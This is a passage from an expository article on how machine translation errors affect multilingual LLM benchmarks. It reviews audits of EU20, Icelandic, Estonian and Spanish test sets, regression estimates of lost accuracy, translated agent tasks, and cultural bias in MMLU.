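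The team also compared EU20 with the Okapi project's ChatGPT translations of three of the same tests. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 49.9% on EU20 and 48.9% on Okapi. But in 22.6% of cases, a model answered one translation correctly and the other incorrectly. Models are also sensitive to harmless changes of wording, so translation errors probably explain only some of these differences.

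### Errors that change the answer

Many translation errors in EU20 are easy to see next to the original text. These examples come from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026).

| Test and language | English | Translation | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, French | "Wrong", of a person's action | *Faux* ("false") | A moral judgement becomes a factual one |
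| MMLU, Slovenian | "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" | *Ni napačno, ni napačno* for both | Two answer options are identical |
| MMLU, French | 600 C.E.–1450 C.E. | *600 à 1450 avant notre ère* | The period moves to before the common era |
| ARC, Danish | Shorter distance | *Kortere tid* ("shorter time") | Stopping distance becomes stopping time |
| GSM8K, Slovenian | Feet and cubic feet | Metres and cubic metres | The calculation no longer works |
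| GSM8K, Danish | Tim lives 2 miles from school | Tim lives 3 km from school | The numbers no longer fit the answer key |

Some changes of unit do less damage. One Romanian problem gives the prices of almonds and walnuts per kilogram instead of per pound. Thellmann and colleagues count this as a serious distortion, but the answer in dollars stays the same if every pound becomes a kilogram.

Some errors were already in the English. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and DeepL accurately translated the mistake into German as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. A model may fail this question in both languages, so a study measuring the harm done by translation has to separate such errors from those that translation introduced.

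### The 2026 quality audit

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked all of EU20 automatically, first for structural faults such as missing text. Across all 20 languages, text was missing from 1,039 of about 200,000 translated HellaSwag items (0.5%) and from 0.2% of MMLU items. Of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, 327 had empty answer options in at least one translation, probably because DeepL has trouble with options that are only sentence fragments. The answer key always pointed to the same option as in English.

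The audit also found mistakes in the worked examples that developers often put before a test question. For ARC, the translated examples mixed an easy and a hard set of questions, while the English ones came from the same set as the test question, which makes comparisons with English less exact. For HellaSwag, the translated examples came from 99 of the test questions, so a prompt could occasionally include the test question and its answer among the examples. With ten examples per prompt, the chance of this is about 0.1%, and it can raise a score by at most about 0.08 points.

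The team repaired the structural faults by retranslating only the missing or defective fields, and released a cleaned version. Because fluent text with the wrong meaning is harder for software to detect than an empty field, the team used two further checks. A large version of xCOMET scored each translation from 0 to 1. Three language models also marked errors, and an item counted as error-free if at least two of them marked none.

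| Test | Median xCOMET score, lowest to highest language | Median length in words | Items judged error-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 0.97–0.98 | 27–44 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 38–59 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79–0.92 | 58–88 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.80–0.90 | 73–99 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 112–183 | 19.3% |

Translation scores differ more between tests than between languages. German, Danish and Swedish had the highest typical scores (about 0.87 to 0.88 across the five tests) and Latvian the lowest (0.75). But even the best-translated language scored much lower on HellaSwag than Latvian did on ARC. In Latvian, the language models found a meaning error in 744 of every 1,000 HellaSwag items.

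HellaSwag does worse partly because its items are longer, which gives the translator more chances to make a mistake. In a sample of EU20, ARC items averaged 5.0 sentences and HellaSwag items 12.3. If every sentence were equally likely to contain an error, ARC's rate of 72.6% error-free items would imply 0.726^(12.3/5), or about 45%, for HellaSwag. The actual rate is 19.3%, so by this rough calculation length explains about half of the difference.

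The kind of text probably explains much of the rest. HellaSwag's answer options continue an unfinished sentence and must fit it grammatically, which is difficult in languages with many word endings. Its wrong options are also deliberately odd. A translator may smooth out the oddness, or an automatic judge may mistake it for a translation error, which would make the audit overstate the number of errors.

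Lower xCOMET scores for longer items could partly reflect a weakness of the metric on long texts. In all five languages that the audit compared, xCOMET rated EU20's version of MMLU above Global-MMLU, even though people had edited Global-MMLU. In Romanian, for instance, the median was 0.93 for EU20 and 0.88 for Global-MMLU. The scores don't show whether this is because DeepL produced better translations than the Google system behind Global-MMLU or because xCOMET is biased toward the style of machine translation.

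### Automatic annotators against professionals

Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators and linguists mark errors in 225 EU20 items to find out how far automatic error marking can be trusted. Each of nine languages, including German, Estonian and Slovenian, had 25 items and one professional. The professionals highlighted each faulty passage, or span, labelled the error's type and severity, and wrote a corrected translation.

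The team then compared these spans with those marked by four language models and by xCOMET. Two annotators rarely highlight exactly the same characters, so a pair of spans counted as a match if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter span. For example, if a professional marks 60 characters, a model marks 40, and they share 34, the overlap is 34/40, or 85%, so the spans match. Recall is the share of the professionals' spans that a model found. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the model's spans that matched a professional's.

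| Annotator | Recall | Span F1 | Spans marked per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.28 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

The professionals marked an average of 6.1 spans per item, so even GPT-5.2 missed more than half of what they found. Its F1 score also varied by language, from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian. Each language had only one professional, so agreement between professionals can't be measured, and part of this variation may come from how strict each one was.

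The last three models in the table judged the translations in the audit. They were better at the simpler task of detecting whether an item contained any error, with F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.88 (GPT-5.2 reached 0.95). The audit's finding that HellaSwag's translations are worse than ARC's is therefore fairly reliable, especially since xCOMET scores show the same difference. But because these models miss so many errors, they probably also label too many items error-free.

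### The regression of correctness on errors

The same team then estimated how many points models lose because of translation errors. They took 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and compared how eight models with 5.6 to 111 billion parameters answered the translations and the English originals, which gave 4,993 observations. They left out HellaSwag, the test with the worst translations, because its deliberately odd endings make it hard to tell a fault in the English from normal task design.

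They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_EN·y_EN + C), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here y is 1 if a model answers the translated question correctly. T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and y_EN is 1 if the same model answers the English question correctly. C contains a separate constant for each language, test and model, so that the effect of a weak model or a difficult language isn't mistaken for an effect of translation errors. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the regression finds the values of β that fit the data best.

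With GPT-5.2's error labels, β_T was −0.41. How much this changes the probability of a correct answer depends on the starting probability. It lowers a 50% chance to about 40%, but a 90% chance only to about 86%. The average marginal effect summarizes these changes in a single figure. For each observation, the model predicts the probability of a correct answer with T = 1 and with T = 0, leaving everything else unchanged. The average marginal effect is the mean difference between the two predictions.

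With GPT-5.2's labels, a translation error lowered accuracy by 6.76 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 10.61). The other three language models' labels gave drops of 5.6 to 7.5 points. With xCOMET's labels the drop was 4.6 points, and its confidence interval just reached zero. Faults in the English text lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in English, a translation error lowered accuracy by 9.0 points with GPT-5.2's labels.

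GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the observations, so the average loss is about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. The models answered 73.0% of the English questions correctly and 58.9% of the translated ones, a gap of about 14 points. Translation errors would then account for about 30% of the gap. The rest could come from the models' weaker command of the languages, from translationese, or from errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

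Even 4.3 points may be too high, and a loss of 2 to 4 points seems a fairer summary. In a second calculation, Thellmann and colleagues predicted what each model would score if no translation contained an error. With GPT-5.2's labels, the predicted scores were 2.0 to 2.5 points higher, and the confidence intervals included zero. The increase was 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral Large's labels and just over 1 point with Llama 4's. The two methods should give nearly the same result for the same labels, and the team doesn't explain why the results differ.

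The ranking of the eight models barely changed in this calculation, with a rank correlation above 0.999. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores by similar amounts and usually don't change the order of leaderboards. The calculation gives only limited support for this conclusion because the formula uses the same β_T for all eight models. This amounts to assuming that an error harms each model about equally, so removing the errors could hardly have changed the order. Other experiments suggest that the order can change. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the choice of translator could reverse which of two models was ahead on Chinese prompts.

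The result is also correlational, because nobody assigned errors to questions at random. A long question about contract law is harder to translate than a short one about magnets, and it may also be harder to answer in Estonian even if translated correctly. Controlling for whether the model answered the English version correctly helps, but a single right or wrong answer is a crude measure of difficulty. Any remaining differences in difficulty would make translation errors look more harmful than they are. Missed errors would make them look less harmful, because some translations counted as clean would be faulty too.

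### Correcting the Spanish MMLU

A more direct test is to correct the translations and test the same model again. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) had already done this on a small scale in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*. They translated 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous topics into Spanish, once with Microsoft's Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered the English originals and both translations. Two experts then examined the questions GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish, and corrected any bad translations.

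| Questions | Azure Translator | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in English, wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| With a translation problem | 59 | 25 |
| Right after correction | 34 | 16 |

Correction fixed 49% of these failures for Azure and 28% for ChatGPT. These fixes amount to 2.8 and 1.3 points of accuracy, respectively, over all 1,194 questions. Both figures are in the same range as the lower estimates for EU20, although the languages, models and translators differ.

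In one question, the right answer was the painter John Constable. Azure translated his name as "Juan Alguacil", using a Spanish word for a constable, but left the other three painters' names unchanged, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Another question asked about the "American multiplication table", an old expression for the rapid growth of the US population. The literal translation doesn't have that meaning in Spanish, and Spanish has no equivalent that a better translator could have used.

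The experts found problems in 59 of Azure's 69 failures, but GPT-4 answered only 34 correctly after the problems were fixed. A translation error in a question is therefore not necessarily why a model got it wrong. The 34 may also slightly overstate how many failures the errors caused, because GPT-4's answers vary from run to run and Plaza and colleagues reran only questions it had failed, so chance could only improve the result. They also didn't check the translations of questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, some of which must have contained harmless errors.

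GPT-4 was suitable for this experiment because it was one of the best models of its time. A model that fails a question in English can't be used to tell whether the translation is at fault. Current models answer nearly all such questions correctly in English, so translation errors probably make up a larger share of their mistakes on the translated versions.

### Merging and ranking several translations

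Having experts correct every question in 20 languages is expensive, so developers would like better automatic translations. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) traces many errors in existing benchmarks to software translating the questions and answer options separately. Each part can be acceptable alone but no longer fit the other, as with XNLI's sentence pairs.

Yukhymenko and colleagues' clearest example comes from a Ukrainian version of WinoGrande, a test in which a model must choose which of two nouns fills a gap. The sentence is roughly "They worried that the wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ was not ruined." In Ukrainian, "bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine. The translation used a neuter verb, so the grammar shows that the answer is "bed". Yukhymenko and colleagues instead write the verb with all its possible endings, which hides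 the gender.

They give a language model the question and its options together, and have it produce several candidate translations, usually five. They compare three ways of using them:

- In best-of-N, the model scores each candidate from 1 to 10 and keeps the highest. This is simple, but models are poor at giving consistent scores and tend to favour candidates in certain positions.
- In Universal Self-Improvement (USI), the model sees all the candidates at once and merges their best parts into a new translation. Five candidates require six calls to the model.
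- In T-RANK, the model ranks the candidates against each other in five rounds. Their order changes each time, so that every candidate appears once in every position. The model then corrects the winner, with the other candidates still in view for comparison. This takes eleven calls.

The rotation in T-RANK is meant to stop the model from favouring translations because of their position, but some bias remained. When the model ranked five Ukrainian translations per MMLU question this way, the translation in second position had the best average rank (2.1) and the one in last position had the worst (3.9).

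The gains were small on ordinary translation tests. For English to Ukrainian on WMT24++, a collection of news, literary and other texts, the COMET score rose from 0.827 for a single translation to 0.843 with best-of-N or USI and 0.845 with T-RANK. Asking the model to check its own single translation lowered the score to 0.821. T-RANK and USI each beat the other in some tests. The researchers recommend USI for short, simple texts and T-RANK for benchmark questions.

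They then retranslated four benchmarks into up to eight languages, including Greek, Turkish and Ukrainian, and tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with existing translations. For Bulgarian, they also had an older version made with the help of professional translators. The last column is calculated from the four models' scores on that version.

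| Test | Change against existing translations, all languages | Change against the professional Bulgarian version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | +3.4 points | −2.5 points |
| ARC, harder questions | +2.4 points | +2.5 points |
| HellaSwag | +1.6 points | +1.7 points |
| MMLU | +0.9 points | −0.8 points |

Yukhymenko and colleagues treat higher scores as evidence of better translation. That is reasonable when the new translation fixes errors that made a question unanswerable, but a translation can also raise scores by giving a grammatical clue to the answer. Hiding the gender of the missing word removes such a clue, so it should make WinoGrande harder. One model scored 3.9 points lower on the new Ukrainian version, but the other three scored higher, so the new translations must have helped them in other ways. A model may also score higher on machine-translated wording because it resembles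 the model's training data.

On the Bulgarian version of WinoGrande, models scored an average of 6 points higher with the new translation than with another machine translation, but 2.5 points lower than with the professional one. The effect also depends on the language. On HellaSwag, all four models improved by 2 to 6 points in Ukrainian, while their Romanian scores hardly changed.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the new MMLU translations with Global-MMLU. It rated the new version better for 62% of the Ukrainian questions and the old one better for 14%. In Lithuanian, the figures were 53% and 25%. This supports the claim that the translations improved overall, though not for every question. However, Gemini may favor wording similar to the translation model's.

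### Translated tasks for agents

Translation errors can do more damage in tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as web search. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start can look for the wrong information, and many of these tests accept only one exact answer.

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated several English agent benchmarks into 11 languages. Google Translate produced a first version, and Cohere's Command A improved it, or translated the task from scratch if Google's version was inadequate. If the improved version had drifted from the original meaning, the pipeline used Google's instead. Native speakers checked 2,200 translations and judged that 94.2% preserved the task well enough to answer it.

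Performance dropped more when more of the task was ordinary language. On maths problems and software repairs, where formulas and code stayed unchanged, agents did almost as well as in English. On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for a general assistant, their success rate fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages.

To see how much of this came from translation, Hofman and colleagues translated the GAIA tasks back into English before giving them to the agent. Its success rate rose to 42.0%. They treat the recovered points as roughly the effect of translation quality, and the remaining 5.4-point gap as a sign of deeper weaknesses in other languages. The opposite seems at least as likely, because translating a task back into English removes the foreign language but can't restore a detail that the first translation lost. The remaining gap could therefore come mostly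 from translation errors, including new ones from the second translation.

A later review of the same GAIA translations found many more problems. In *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), linguists revised the translations in five languages, changing between 81% of the tasks in German and 100% in Hindi. The answer to one task was "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key gave the word for a lion cub. The native speakers who checked MAPS judged whether questions were answerable, which would not catch a faulty key. However, Hofman and colleagues describe the answers as identical in all languages, so it is unclear whether such keys affected their results.

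Three models' success rates were 10.9 to 32.7 points higher on the revised tasks, depending on the model and language. GPT-5.4 reached 63.6% in German, compared with 66.7% in English. These gains are much larger than the estimates for multiple-choice tests, but they need independent confirmation because the researchers work for LILT, a translation company with a commercial interest in careful human review. The linguists also adapted tasks to local culture and adjusted their difficulty, so part of the gain may come from those changes rather than from corrected errors.

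Developers still build such tests without a full human check. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which compares GPT-5.4 with two other commercial models, uses a set of machine-translated tasks that nobody has corrected in full. People have examined the models' additional failures outside English in only a few of the benchmark's languages.

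## Test sets for small languages

EU20 covers European languages that commercial systems translate fairly well. For most other languages, translation is worse and tests of any kind are rare, so developers often have to choose between a machine-translated test and no test. One research group translated four tests into 198 languages and found the results useful, with reservations. Another read samples of the benchmarks for Icelandic and advises against machine translation unless a speaker has checked it.

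### Four tests in 198 languages

In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used NLLB to translate the English tests XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze one sentence at a time. In PAWS-X, a model decides whether two sentences paraphrase each other. In XCOPA, it picks the likelier of two causes or effects of an event, and in XStoryCloze, the likelier of two endings to a short story. Human translations of each test existed in only 7 to 15 languages.

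The team tested three older models. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples and prompted BLOOMZ and Aya-101, two instruction-tuned multilingual models. The prompted models couldn't handle the "neutral" answer in XNLI, so the team merged it with "contradiction" and asked only whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

For 25 languages, at least one test also has a human translation. The table shows the average absolute difference between scores on the two versions, calculated from the team's rounded scores.

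| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMZ | Aya-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI | 2.6 points | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| PAWS-X | 1.3 points | not tested | not tested |
| XCOPA | 4.8 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| XStoryCloze | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 4.7 points |

The languages also ranked in a similar order on both versions, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that machine-translated tests can show in which languages a model is relatively strong or weak. These correlations compare languages for one model at a time, so they don't show whether the tests would rank different models correctly.

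Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues have become more cautious about their own results. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, called machine translation "a valid alternative to human translation" for test sets. The 2025 version has almost the same accuracy figures but calls machine translation "not yet a fully reliable method".

### When similar scores are weak evidence

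Some of the small differences are weak evidence of translation quality, because a model that is guessing will get about the same score however bad the translation is. On the merged XNLI, a model that always answers "no" is right two-thirds of the time, and BLOOMZ scored only 65 to 74%. On XCOPA, where guessing gives 50%, BLOOMZ scored 50% in Turkish on both versions.

Aya-101 did much better on the stories, scoring 83 to 95% on the human translations. Its accuracy was lower on the machine-translated version in nine of ten languages, by 8 points in Basque, Burmese and Russian. The reliability of a translated test may therefore depend on the model as well as the task, and current models are far stronger than Aya-101.

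The human translations aren't a perfect standard either. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, had native speakers label random samples of 200 XNLI items and compared their answers with the dataset's labels.

| Version of XNLI | Answers that matched the key |
| --- | --- |
| Original English | 90.5% |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
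| Hindi, Google's translation | 80% |
| Urdu, human translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google's translation | 71% |

One human translation into Urdu turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day, so the sentence no longer contradicted "It was a relaxing day." XLM-R scored 5 points higher on NLLB's Hindi translation and 7 points higher on its Urdu translation than on the human versions. Errors like this probably explain the difference better than translationese, which Rajaee and colleagues suggest as the reason for such gains.

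Automatic filtering helped only sometimes. Rajaee and colleagues used Gemma 3 to mark major errors and removed items with more than two. Across 35 combinations of test and language, filtering narrowed the gap between Aya-101's scores on the two versions in 12 and widened it in 4. It made no difference in the other 19, some of which had no gap to begin with.

The evidence is strongest for short classification tasks in languages that have good translators. According to the 2024 preprint, question answering is harder because NLLB tends to add made-up text around short answers such as names and dates. It also skips sentences when given a whole paragraph. For more than 170 of the 198 languages, there was no human version to compare with.

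### How the choice of languages raises an average

Rajaee and colleagues used their large test set to check whether existing benchmarks cover a representative selection of languages. Human-translated tests tend to exist for languages with available translators and more text online, and models tend to be better at these languages. An average over them can therefore overstate how well a model handles languages in general, even if every translation is perfect.

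Suppose, to take an invented example, that there are four low-resource languages and that a benchmark covers only A and B.

| Language | In the benchmark? | True accuracy | Score with translation errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 76% | 74% |
| B | Yes | 72% | 70% |
| C | No | 60% | 54% |
| D | No | 56% | 50% |

The benchmark's true average is 74%, and the average over all four languages is 66%. The 8-point difference is the selection effect alone, since these scores contain no translation errors. Suppose that translation errors lower scores by 2 points in A and B but by 6 points in C and D. The averages become 72% and 62%, so the selection effect appears to be 10 points. If errors lowered scores equally in every language, the difference would stay at 8 points.

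In the real comparison, a language is low-resource if it made up more than 0% but less than 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Each cell below shows the average for the low-resource languages in the original test, followed by the average for all low-resource languages in the translated version.

| Test | BLOOMZ | Aya-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XNLI, merged answers | 70.9 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 75.5 |
| XCOPA | 63.0 / 54.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 |
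| XStoryCloze | 79.4 / 64.5 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the usual selection of languages overstates performance on low-resource languages by as much as 8.7 points. Their figures for BLOOMZ on the stories imply an overstatement of almost 15 points. But Aya-101's average was lower on the original languages in two of the three tests.

The averages on the original tests also seem to depend on very few languages. All three of BLOOMZ's averages match its scores in Swahili alone, which is apparently the only language in this group that those tests cover. If so, the BLOOMZ results show that Swahili is easier for it than most other low-resource languages. This is a real selection effect, but its size could be quite different for another language.

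Some of the difference may also come from translation errors, as in the invented example. Both averages use machine-translated tests, but the quality of NLLB's translations varies. They resembled human translations less for low-resource languages than for larger ones, and least for languages that were not in XLM-R's training data. On XNLI, where guessing gives 33%, XLM-R scored 75% in Venetian, which is close to Italian, and 41% in Wolof. Without a Wolof speaker to check the test, nobody can tell how much of the low score is due to the translation.

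### The audit of Icelandic benchmarks

Icelandic is a small language, but it has more resources than most of the 198 languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 benchmarks from the two public leaderboards for Icelandic. The Icelandic company Miðeind runs one, and the other belongs to EuroEval, a project that compares models in European languages.

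Three members of the team, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, read a random 10% of each benchmark, up to 250 items. They labelled each item valid, flawed (for example in spelling or grammar), or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and clearly poor machine translation.

| Benchmark | How developers made it | Items read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid, nearly all severely flawed |
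| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Less than 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model | 250 | Less than half valid |
| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 | None severely flawed |

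Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, produced both versions of ARC. Readers can therefore learn little about a benchmark's quality from the name of its translator, since the same model's output can differ so much.

Some errors are obvious to any speaker. EuroEval's version of "Which protist is a bi-flagellate autotroph?" leaves the last two words in English and translates "protist" (a single-celled organism) as "antibody". Another item consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version replaces English names with Icelandic ones, which is reasonable for an invented pupil, but it also changes Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson".

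Human involvement didn't always prevent errors. The Belebele paper states that the translators used no machine translation, but the correct answer to one question in the Icelandic version is a list of countries that includes *kalkúnn* (turkey, the bird) instead of *Tyrkland* (Turkey, the country). Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that a translator used machine translation anyway. ScaLA, a grammar test, uses native Icelandic sentences and makes some of them ungrammatical by deleting or swapping words. Some of the altered sentences are still correct, but the answer key marks them as wrong.

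Automatic checks also miss language-specific problems. GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in tools that score translations, needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of an occupation. Few Icelandic occupation words have separate feminine forms, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented some of these forms. A newer Claude model then accepted about 87% of the Icelandic pairs, but Ingimundarson and colleagues think the true share of good pairs is lower.

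Some researchers advise developers to avoid machine-translated benchmarks, especially where machine translation is still not fluent or nobody has checked even a sample. They also warn against questions written by a language model, and recommend material that native speakers wrote, such as Icelandic school exams. They argue mainly that a translated test can't be better than the translator. In a 2024 competition, human translations into Icelandic scored 93.1 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored 81.9. They also worry that tuning models to do well on such tests will make the models' Icelandic worse.

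The audit by Ingimundarson and colleagues has some weaknesses. The annotators often knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, and they agreed only weakly about how serious the flaws in HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval's ARC were. Those three benchmarks don't count towards EuroEval's published ranking. A model may also understand a clumsy question and answer it correctly, so a flawed item doesn't necessarily produce a wrong score. The researchers did not measure whether any of the flaws change how models rank.

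### The effect on scores in Estonian

For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) had a translation student and a professional translate all 1,767 WinoGrande test questions into Estonian. They compared this version with machine translations by OpenAI models. The table gives average accuracy, using the machine translation made with a short, simple prompt.

| Models tested | English | Estonian, human translation | Estonian, machine translation |
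| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five commercial models | 88.2% | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| Four larger open models | 80.3% | 74.8% | 68.9% |
| Three small open models | 55.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% |

The better models lost about 6 points, while the small models, which did little better than guessing, lost almost nothing. Some of the loss occurred because the human translators also repaired 89 questions that were already ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct in English. The four larger open models lost about 4.6 points on the 1,617 questions that the translators neither repaired nor adapted to Estonia.

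The student who had done the human translation found that machine translation had changed the meaning of 15% of these 1,617 questions. In one, a dog bites a cat in English and the cat bites the dog in Estonian. The larger open models scored 11.8 points lower on the altered questions than on the human versions, and about 3 points lower on the rest. By this calculation, changed meaning accounts for roughly two-fifths of the loss. Some of the remainder may come from answer options that don't fit the gap in the sentence because they have the wrong case ending.

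A much longer prompt, with worked examples and specific warnings about Estonian grammar, reduced the share of altered questions to 12% but hardly changed the scores.

All 12 models ranked in the same order on the human translation and the simple machine translation. But the machine translation made the commercial models look almost 7 points worse in Estonian than in English, while the difference on the human translation was 0.4 points.

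### Coverage against verification

The Estonian results complicate both positions. The Estonian translation was most misleading for comparing languages, which is what Rajaee and colleagues want to use translated tests for. It did not change the ranking of models within Estonian, the kind of ranking that concerns Ingimundarson and colleagues. But this is one test in one language. A benchmark as bad as the Icelandic HellaSwag could well give a different ranking, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that the leading model on Chinese prompts changed with the translator.

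Comparisons between languages can be misleading even when the test questions are professionally translated. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% on MGSM in English but only 80.0% in French. Using software that could read French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting questions raised it by another 8.4. The final gap was 1.2 points. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because the team repeatedly retranslated or reworded questions that strong models failed until the models could solve them. This doesn't affect the 10-point gain from number formats.

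Covering many languages with rough tests is still reasonable when the alternative is no information. A good score on a rough test is some evidence that a model can handle the language, although it could also mean that the translator left in words from a larger language. A low score is harder to interpret because either the model or the translation could be at fault. Rough tests in 198 languages are therefore most useful for deciding where to look more closely, and are a poor basis for claiming that a model is 10 points worse in one language than in another or for tracking small improvements.

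The Icelandic results don't transfer directly to the 198-language tests. ARC contains scientific terms and HellaSwag contains long, odd fragments, while XNLI and XCOPA mostly use short everyday sentences. But NLLB is a weaker translator than the best current language models, and it has far less text to learn from in many of the 198 languages than in Icelandic. Native speakers would have to check a sample in each language to determine how accurate the translations are.

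### A minimum check by speakers

Such a check can be fairly small. For *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, native speakers review 90 or 91 translated passages per language. They compare each passage with the English, mark it as acceptable or as having a minor or major issue, and note the type of any error. They are told not to report a problem merely because they would have worded the passage differently.

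If a reviewer finds no major errors in 90 randomly chosen items, the true share of items with major errors is probably below about 3.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If 9 of the 90 have major errors, the true share is probably between 5 and 18%. These estimates are precise enough to reject a very bad benchmark, but not to justify comparing scores that differ by 2 points.

Reviewers should also answer the questions without seeing the key, as Agrawal and colleagues' annotators did. This can reveal a wrong key or an ambiguous question that looks fine next to the English. Two annotators answered every question in the human translation of the Estonian test and agreed with the key 95% and 92% of the time, which gives an idea of the agreement to expect from a sound test. A second reviewer is useful for at least part of the sample, given how much the Icelandic annotators disagreed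 about severity.

Software can help reviewers find items to check beyond the random sample. Thellmann and colleagues recommend using automatic checks to decide where limited human effort is most valuable, and Peter and colleagues looked first at questions that most strong models got wrong. This method missed a German question in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", because most models guessed the intended meaning. Items chosen this way can't replace the random sample, because they would make the benchmark look worse than it is.

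If there is money to pay translators, a small human-translated test set is a further safeguard. Developers can compare models on both sets to see whether the machine-translated questions favour one model.

Checking 90 items in each of 198 languages would take about 18,000 judgements. Aya's volunteers wrote far more new request-and-response pairs than that, but in only 65 languages. For many of the other languages, finding a speaker who can do the work is probably harder than paying them.

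## Translated MMLU against exams written in the language

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would contain questions about American law and history, while a Swedish exam covers other topics. A developer who uses the translated test to judge how well a model will serve Swedish users needs it to lead to the same conclusions about models as the Swedish exam. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, use the term "proxy validity" for how well a score on a translated test can stand in for a score on a native one.

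### Culturally sensitive questions in MMLU

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on knowing a particular place or culture. They took 50 English questions from each of the 57 subjects and had 200 annotators mark whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators marked the same kind of knowledge, and as culturally agnostic otherwise.

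Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) were sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels and African cultures for 1.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the questions about Western culture concerned the United States. In the humanities, 68% of questions were sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios was sensitive, because the instructions require a judgement by US moral standards.

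Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in 42 languages on all 2,850 questions, on the culturally agnostic subset and on the culturally sensitive subset. On average, 3.4 models ranked differently on the agnostic questions than on the full set, and 5.7 did on the sensitive ones. The researchers conclude that cultural content distorts rankings on translated MMLU.

The subsets differ in size and subject, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so rankings on the agnostic subset and the full set are bound to be similar. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive subset but 10% of the agnostic one, so a model that is mainly good at mathematics would rank lower on the sensitive subset whatever it knew about American culture. Singh and colleagues report that the sensitive questions also changed rankings more in a smaller version with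 200 questions of each kind, which controls for size but not necessarily for subject.

Thellmann and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They ranked 29 models on equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic MMLU questions in English and five other languages. The two rankings disagreed on fewer than one in twenty pairs of models. The models range from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, and rankings are hard to reverse when models differ so much in strength.

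These labels can't replace a native test. Removing the sensitive questions from a Swahili version of MMLU makes it less American, but doesn't add any questions about Tanzania.

### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

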